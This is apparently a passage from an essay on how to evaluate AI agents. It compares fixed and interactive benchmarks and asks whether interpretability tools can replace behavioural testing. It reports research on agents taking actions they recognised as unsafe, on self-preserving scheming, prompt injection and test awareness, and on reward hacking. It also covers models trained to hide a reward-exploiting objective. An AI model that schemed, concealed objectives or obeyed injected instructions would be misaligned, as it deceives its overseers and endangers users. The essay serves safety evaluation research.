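1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

If the model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, five attempts give the script an 83% chance of success. The average of this chance over all tasks is called pass@k, the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Researchers often report it as a measure of ability. D'Oro and colleagues proved that in a perfectly predictable fixed environment, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k. With enough attempts, the script's score approaches 100% on any such benchmark where the model has some chance of solving every task.

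DigiWorld, their own benchmark, has 15 phone apps. It varies the details of the request, the data stored in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen, which gives over 3.2 million combinations. A tap in the same place may hit a different button, so the variations change the results of the agent's actions as well as the look of the screen. The script still completed a few tasks, such as logging out, where the button never moves.

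Unlike O'Regan and Noë's broken missile, which registered images but couldn't use them properly, the script registers nothing. It clearly lacks mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, yet it scored 71.1% on a respected interactive benchmark.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost half of DigiWorld and had to find the successful actions in the first place, so it was not necessarily working blind too. A more realistic worry is that a model's training data might include successful runs of the same tasks. The model could then partly repeat what it had learned, and we couldn't tell this from its score in a fixed environment.

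Claude's performance was also unsteady when the environment varied. Its success rate rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points when only the visual theme changed, and by 14 when only the starting screen changed. Some of this variation must be chance, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time under identical conditions.

### What happens when a model has to explore?

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find out the layout of a space by exploring it. An agent started in one of three connected rooms containing twelve objects in total. For up to 20 steps, it could turn, walk to an object it could see, or look at what was in front of it. It then answered questions about the layout, such as which direction one object was from another. In one version the agent received short descriptions ("chair is front-left and near"), and in the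 other it received images.

For comparison, the models also received a log of what a scripted explorer had seen in the rooms, so they did not have to explore the rooms themselves. They were then asked the same kinds of questions.

| Model | Text, given a log | Text, exploring | Images, given a log | Images, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
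| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |

Every model did worse when it explored for itself. GPT-5.2 often went through a new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the room half explored, and it tended to stop exploring too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually turned around to scan a room before moving on.

In the text version, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Gemini when given the logs, although Gemini was the better explorer. This mismatch depends on the choice of log. The log in the table came from a sophisticated program that kept looking until no ambiguity was left. When Zhang and colleagues used a shorter log from a simpler program, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 and Gemini 86.7. That fixed test ranked the models correctly, although both still scored higher than when they explored.

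Zhang and colleagues cite Held and Hein's kitten experiment as evidence that exploring helps, but their own experiment isn't yoked, because the passive model gets a better view than it would have found by itself. The comparison therefore measures how well a model chooses where to look, not whether it learns more from observations it caused.

When GPT-5.2 and Gemini received a correct map of the rooms, they scored about 95% in both the text and image versions. In text, GPT-5.2 lost about 5 points when it had to work out the map from a good log, and another 18 when it had to explore. With images, it lost about 38 points when working from the log and another 11 when exploring. So a fixed test could measure most of its difficulty with images.

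Some of the objects were also moved after the agent had explored, and the agent had to go back and look for changes. Models often kept reporting an object's old position after seeing it in its new place, especially with images. Language models in conversation stick to their early answers in much the same way.

Poor exploration hurts an agent more in games where it has to discover the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games in which the player sees a short string of characters and isn't told how anything works or how to win. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games. When the researchers gave it a short description of the rules and the winning condition, but no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the practice mode, where players can experiment freely.

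Gemini could plan well enough to win once it knew the rules. But discovering a rule requires both choosing a useful experiment and drawing the right conclusion from it, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. A tester could give Gemini the record of someone else's experiments, without the conclusions, and see how many games it wins.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better-known set of games based on coloured grids. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent is "never told the objective nor provided instructions". Under the scoring described in *VISTA* (2026), an agent gets full credit for completing a level in as many actions as a first-time human player, less if it needs more actions, and nothing if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more.

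In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) compare how people and a fairly small language model play one of these games. The player carries a key that has to match a figure at the goal, and stepping on certain tiles turns the key or changes its colour. In one recording, a person matched the key and then stepped on the turning tile again, which undid the match but showed her again what the tile did. In 9 of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key again like this before entering the goal.

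In one of the model's plays, it thought at first that it had picked up the tile. It then walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened whether or not this explanation was right, so succeeding taught the model nothing about the tile. It corrected the mistake only later. (People may have had other reasons for stepping on the tile twice, as Aioanei and colleagues point out.)

However, when Aioanei and colleagues trained the model to check its rules much more often, it completed fewer new levels in the same amount of time.

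The strongest models now play these games very well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September 2026 and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December. So the weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues found in older models are poor evidence that language models can't explore.

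It is less clear how well this skill transfers to other games. Prime Agent, a product that runs Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but did no better than Opus 5 alone on the two hardest levels of DiG-bench. The models that Battleday and colleagues tested on DiG-bench with a basic harness solved only 9 of the 20 games between them, although each game was won by at least one person on a first attempt.

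### Changing only the harness

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one of two harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier turns and uses compaction, which shortens a long history to fit in the context.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
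| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

At medium effort, changing the harness made a difference of 60 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

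The main change was to the model's memory, and the games responded to its moves as before. So although a harness partly resembles a body, these results don't clearly support the idea that competence depends on having the right body. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, even if her eyes and hands worked perfectly.

Aioanei and colleagues came closer to changing the model's senses, because they changed its input. They added a computed summary to every turn, listing things like the effects of recent actions and failed moves. In runs of ten games, the model completed 43, 42 and 41 levels with the summaries, and 45 and 45 without them. The difference is small, but the summaries didn't help. They took up space in the context, so the harness cut the model's own history more often.

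Running Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro inside general-purpose agent software, with its extra tools, didn't improve their results on the hardest DiG-bench games either. This may be because the basic harness already preserved their reasoning where it could. In Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati's *Tycho* (2026), the newest models average at least 98.68 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in every condition, and the choice of harness mainly affects how many actions they take and how much they cost to run.

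Aioanei and colleagues also tested some of their changes with both fixed inputs and whole games. They found points where the model had misread something, then resent the recorded request from each point and collected 16 replies at a time. At one point in the game FT09, only 7 of 48 replies led to the same next step as a successful play. When they added a note stating the fact the model had missed, 11 of 16 did. Advising the model to check its work didn't help.

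They then added such notes to a larger package of improvements and had the model play all 25 public games 39 times with the package and 39 times without it. The average scores were 19.19 with it and 18.84 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Because the package included other changes, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. Still, anyone who had looked only at the model's next reply would probably have expected a larger improvement.

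Their most useful method combines a fixed history with interaction. They restored a failed game and the model's conversation at a chosen point, then let the model play on ten times with a proposed fix and ten times without it. At four such points, the model completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations without a fix. A tester who tried a fix once and saw the model succeed could easily mistake luck for the effect of the fix.

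One fix was a note about a change the model had missed because it was acting too quickly. It had made seven clicks in a row and seen only the board before and after them. The fourth click turned a bar orange, and the fifth turned it grey again. The note raised completions at that point from 9 in 20 to 17 in 20. At points in three other games, similar notes led the model to mention the missed colour in 29 of 30 continuations, compared with 9 of 30 without a note, but it completed the level in 14 of 30 either way.

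### Recognising a danger and refraining from it

In those games, noticing something didn't always change what the model did. This is more worrying when an agent notices that an action is unsafe and takes it anyway.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and cites three studies in which agents recognised unsafe actions and then carried them out anyway. In one of them, AGENTSAFE, models control a simulated robot and receive hazardous instructions. Even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost none. Another, ODCV-Bench, puts agents under pressure to reach a business target that they can meet by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. Some agents recognised that they were violating a rule and continued. The review did not verify these findings independently, but it is significant that several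 quite different benchmarks found similar behaviour.

A written question can easily miss the gap between recognizing risky behavior and avoiding it. In R-Judge, for example, models read records of what other agents have done and judge whether it was risky, so a model could get every answer right and still do the same things itself.

But a fixed test can also measure this gap if the tester writes a history that stops just before the dangerous step, gives the model its usual tools and sees what it does next.

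An agent's behavior also depends on its tools. Li and colleagues describe how Hopman and colleagues studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals, for example by trying to preserve itself. Removing a single tool reduced the rate from 59% to 3%. The drop seems to reflect the missing tool rather than a much more trustworthy model. A tester who left out this tool would have seen almost no scheming, and the company might then have deployed the agent with the tool.

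Another disposition is whether an agent checks that its actions have worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on tasks such as rebooking a train or processing a return. In 12 of the tasks, the agent's first attempt at an important operation produced an unclear reply, and the operation had worked in some cases but not others. A careful agent would check whether the booking existed, or try again in a way that couldn't create a second one.

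In 235 of the 310 cases where an agent received an unclear reply, it neither checked nor retried successfully. When the operation had worked, the agents completed 67 of 180 tasks, almost as many as the 70 they completed with clear replies. When the operation had failed, they completed only 14. A benchmark that included only operations that had worked would have made the unclear replies look nearly harmless.

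Other agents are also part of an agent's surroundings. In SafeAgents, a study described by Li and colleagues, attacks from the RedCode benchmark succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with a central coordinator. In another study, PsySafe, researchers gave malicious personality traits to one or more agents in a group, and the other agents followed their lead. Input filters mostly missed the danger because it emerged as the agents talked to each other, not in the initial request.

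Testing a model alone can therefore make its behaviour in a team look better than it is. A tester could catch part of the problem by giving the model a fixed history in which another agent proposes something dangerous, but would have to guess what the agents would write to each other.

### Would real work settle the question?

Suppose two models score the same on an index that combines many benchmarks, but one does much better when people grade its work on real jobs. That would be a good reason not to choose a model by the index alone, but weak evidence about interaction in particular.

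Real tasks can be longer and more open-ended than benchmark tasks, and people who grade a report by hand notice things that an automatic check misses. Any of these differences could favour one model over the other. The index may also include interactive tests, in which case the disagreement is partly between two kinds of interactive test. To isolate the effect of interaction, a tester would have to give both models the same work twice, once as a series of prepared situations and once as a job to carry out, and grade both versions the same way.

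### Where interactive tests go wrong

Interactive safety benchmarks often disagree with each other. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in something they read, such as an email. The fourth was ODCV-Bench. These are some of the results, where higher numbers are less safe:

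| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed overall using Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.10, no better than chance.

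Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because refusing to help a criminal is different from noticing a trick in an email, and there is no reason for the same models to be good at both. It is harder to explain why Claude and GPT-5.4 always fell for hidden instructions on AgentDojo and never did on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo scores reflect a real weakness, because the models' results were consistent across simulated workplaces. But a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same consistency. InjecAgent is also little help in ranking the models, since ten of the twelve scored zero.

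Most of these tests are also unrealistic. Of the 40 benchmarks in the review, 34 use simplified sandboxes and only one uses a live environment. Li and colleagues suspect that this makes agents look safer than they are. Agents in OpenAgentSafety use real tools, such as a browser and a command line, inside an isolated system. They behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even when the user's request was harmless. In ToolEmu, where a language model only imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from realism, because the two benchmarks used different tasks, but an agent in a crude simulation may well seem safe just because it can't get far enough to do damage.

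Interactive tests also cost more. ARC Prize spent $26,098 testing GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in its standard harness. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the environment takes up about 34% of total testing time on WebArena, which simulates websites, and 41% on TAU2-Bench, which uses a language model as a simulated user. Yang and colleagues reduce this time by using scheduling puzzles whose facts are all in ordinary files. The agent still decides what to look up, and therefore what it sees, but the tester doesn't need to run a website or a second model.

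High costs can lead testers to run each task only a few times, which makes the results less certain than they look. If an agent fails all three runs of a task, a common formula for the margin of error gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if three failures proved that the agent could never succeed. In simulations based on DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues found that with three runs, this formula's range included the true success rate only 25% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval instead, which included the true rate close to the intended 95% of the time.

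Interaction can also make it easier for an agent to recognise a test. An agent that can explore its environment has more chances to notice that a simulated company has no old emails, or that every file dates from the same afternoon. A fixed history copied from real work gives the agent less to inspect and contains no invented details, although the agent may still notice if something is missing or out of date.

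## Could examining a model's internals replace testing it in interaction?

A company could try to learn what its model will do by looking inside it instead of designing better tests. A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the calculations that turn a text into activations and then into an output. If the company understood all of this, it might not have to watch the model work.

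The AI counterpart of O'Regan and Noë's claim about the brain is that knowing a model's weights and activations isn't enough to understand what it can and will do. In one sense this is obviously true, because the same activations can lead to harmless or disastrous results depending on the environment, as with the command to empty the "cache" folder. But an engineer can use the activations to estimate how likely the agent was to issue the command, which may be what she wants to know.

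### Where the comparison with the brain breaks down

Engineers can record every activation in a model, copy the model, and run it again from the same state. This lets them keep its internal state the same while changing its surroundings, which nobody has done with a person's brain.

The claim about AI also concerns behaviour rather than experience, so someone who wants to know whether an agent will delete her files can ignore the dispute between Block and O'Regan. But what the agent will do over many turns depends on its environment as well as its weights.

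O'Regan and Noë's imaginary projection room applies better to AI models. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that appears whenever a model lies. The pattern might cause the lie, or it might only appear with topics that the model tends to lie about. Finding the pattern doesn't explain the lying, but the researcher can at least remove it and see whether the model still lies.

### Probes, features and interventions

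The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. If *h* is the list of activations, a probe for lying calculates

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from examples that someone has labelled as lies or honest statements. A probe therefore looks only for what its maker thought of.

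Sparse autoencoders, which are less restricted, are separate models that learn to rebuild activations from a small number of "features". Researchers then try to name these features. One might be active when the text is about chocolate in recipes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of this work is unnecessary because most individual neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis, but if he is right, internals could become much easier to read.

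Researchers change a feature to find out what it does. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. Adding a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm reduced its accuracy to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

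These results are preliminary, but they show much more than a matching pattern on a screen. They involve no environment and don't need one, because everything of interest happens within a single reply.

Activations exist only while a model is processing something, so someone still has to choose what text to give it. This is the same problem as choosing contexts for a static benchmark, except that the activations may reveal a disposition even when the model's reply to the text looks normal.

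### The search for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

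*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only send the model messages, while the others had its weights and training data. The result doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because the training data contained the invented documents.

Later work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who replaced the human teams with AI agents, suggests that the data mattered a lot. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have helped partly by letting the agents search indirectly for incriminating text.

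Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that doesn't need those documents. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both started as copies of the model under investigation, but the researchers trained them on generic text, scoring them on how close the rebuilt activation was to the original. The researchers then gave the tool to an auditing agent.

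The agent could then discover the objective without any training data. In a typical success, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and read the activations from that reply. In the tool's descriptions of those activations, the chocolate was an example of a known reward-model bias. So the agent found the odd behaviour by talking to the model and its cause by reading the activations. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent discovered.

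In a separate check, some descriptions named the Oxford study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" This is good evidence that activations can reveal a disposition before anyone has seen it in behaviour. But the tool's descriptions also contain invented details, such as a king who never appears in a text about his dynasty, and their usefulness depended on which layer the researchers trained the tool on. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but never the general idea behind them.

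### Fifty-six models with secrets

One hidden objective is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues gave models 14 hidden behaviours and made four versions of each, varying how they taught the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times with each set of tools.

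The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. For models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on average.

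The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. In one version, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features connected with AI governance led it to ask about policy. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent detect this. On one version, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

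A likely explanation is that several of the internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts came from someone at Anthropic, the activations may have contained nothing unusual.

A better investigator might get more out of the same tools. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they implanted each behaviour with narrow training, and that such behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that develop on their own.

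Some methods start from the weights instead. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model with hidden knowledge could fail every question about hacking and still have the competence, so examining its internals would correct a mistake that behavioural testing makes likely.

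### Predicting a change of character

Internal methods have an even clearer advantage when the disposition doesn't exist yet. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" in 2025, partly to predict how training would change a model's character.

To make a vector for flattery, researchers start from a description of the trait, and have the model produce some flattering replies and some that aren't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

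v = mean(h, flattering) − mean(h, not flattering).

If there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in flattering replies and (1, 1) in the others, the vector would be (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations makes the model more flattering, and subtracting a multiple makes it less flattering. Researchers can also monitor how far the activations lie in that direction.

To predict how training would change a model, Chen and colleagues compared the answers in the training data with those the model would give to the same questions. If the training answers lie further in the direction of flattery, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. A developer could find those answers and remove them before training. No test of behaviour could do this directly, because the model isn't yet disposed to flatter.

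The method still requires running the model, first to make the vector and then to get the model's own answers for comparison. Chen and colleagues also had to train models and question them afterwards to check the predictions. They measured character by the models' answers to questions, so it is a further assumption that the same vector predicts what an agent will do on the thirtieth turn of a task.

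### From short prompts to long runs

Examining a model's internals may not replace testing it in interaction, because those internals can change during a conversation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety research, models drift along an internal "Assistant Axis" during emotional conversations, and this drift is associated with more harmful replies. A model's position on this axis after one message would therefore be a poor guide to its position later. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by tracking activations from turn to turn and intervening when their path suggests that the model is starting to go wrong.

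Lie detectors don't transfer reliably either. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites earlier work in which their performance varied with the setting and the type of lie. It therefore treats falsifying, concealing and equivocating as separate targets, and reads activations at the points where an agent reports on its work. A probe trained on single prompts may still work in a long agent run, but relying on it without checking would be rash.

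Long outputs also create a simpler problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript. In a test involving blackmail, this suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions, apparently because the remark was a tiny part of a response thousands of tokens long. If a remark takes up 20 tokens out of 5,000, a sample of 50 has about an 18% chance of including any of it.

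The method worked better elsewhere, flagging more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but more realistic prompts generally reduced the signs of suspicion. The method is valuable because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

Monitoring a model while it works avoids having to guess which contexts will come up. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an agent is cheating to earn a reward. These probes are useful because the agent is acting, so they supplement interaction but can't replace it.

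Audits before release have missed serious problems. After its models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic wrote that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its audits have used both behavioural and internal methods, so the failure wasn't specific to internal methods. But Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, which suggests that it still sees a need to test models by having them carry out tasks.

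Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a researcher who learns why a model behaves well in conversation can't assume that the same mechanism will operate when the model repairs software. This may be avoidable, since *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that training generalises when it teaches models reasons in varied contexts.

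Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now puts more effort into monitoring and finding the causes of bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Both teams still study models' internals. Lindsey thinks this work is becoming more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

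### What if we could simulate the environment?

The strongest reply to the sensorimotor view is that these limits come from today's tools, and that with the weights, the harness and an accurate model of the environment, we could calculate everything the agent would do. This reply is correct about prediction, for the same reason that a complete table of the agent's responses would be enough to predict its behavior.

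But to do the calculation, we would run the agent's model on the first context to get its first command. The second context depends on what that command does, so we would pass the command to our model of the environment and get back a result, such as an error message. Then we would run the agent's model on that result, and so on. This is an interactive evaluation in a simulated environment, with no real files at risk.

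The reply therefore shows that the interaction doesn't have to be with the real world, but it doesn't show that inspecting the weights can replace interaction.

Sometimes we can predict an agent's behaviour without simulating its interactions. For example, we could work out how long two hypothetical delivery robots would spend off their paths because each robot followed a simple rule. If researchers found similar rules in a language model, they could predict some of its behaviour without going through every turn. Studying the model's internals is one way to look for such rules and to find out when they stop applying.

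The results of interactive testing also depend on how accurate the simulated environment is. If it differs from the real one in an important way on 1% of turns, about 37% of 100-turn runs will avoid such a difference (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that replaying real conversations and simulating deployments measures misbehaviour more accurately, so developers can evidently make simulations good enough to be useful. Internal methods can also help by checking whether the model represents the environment as simulated.

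Even a perfect simulation would not explain the model's behavior. It would show Marks and colleagues' model putting chocolate in a recipe, but the model might do that because it had read a lot of dessert recipes. Its training covered only 47 of the 52 biases in the invented study. An auditor who knows that the model is exploiting reward models can look up the other five and test those next. Someone who has only watched the model would have no particular reason to try them.
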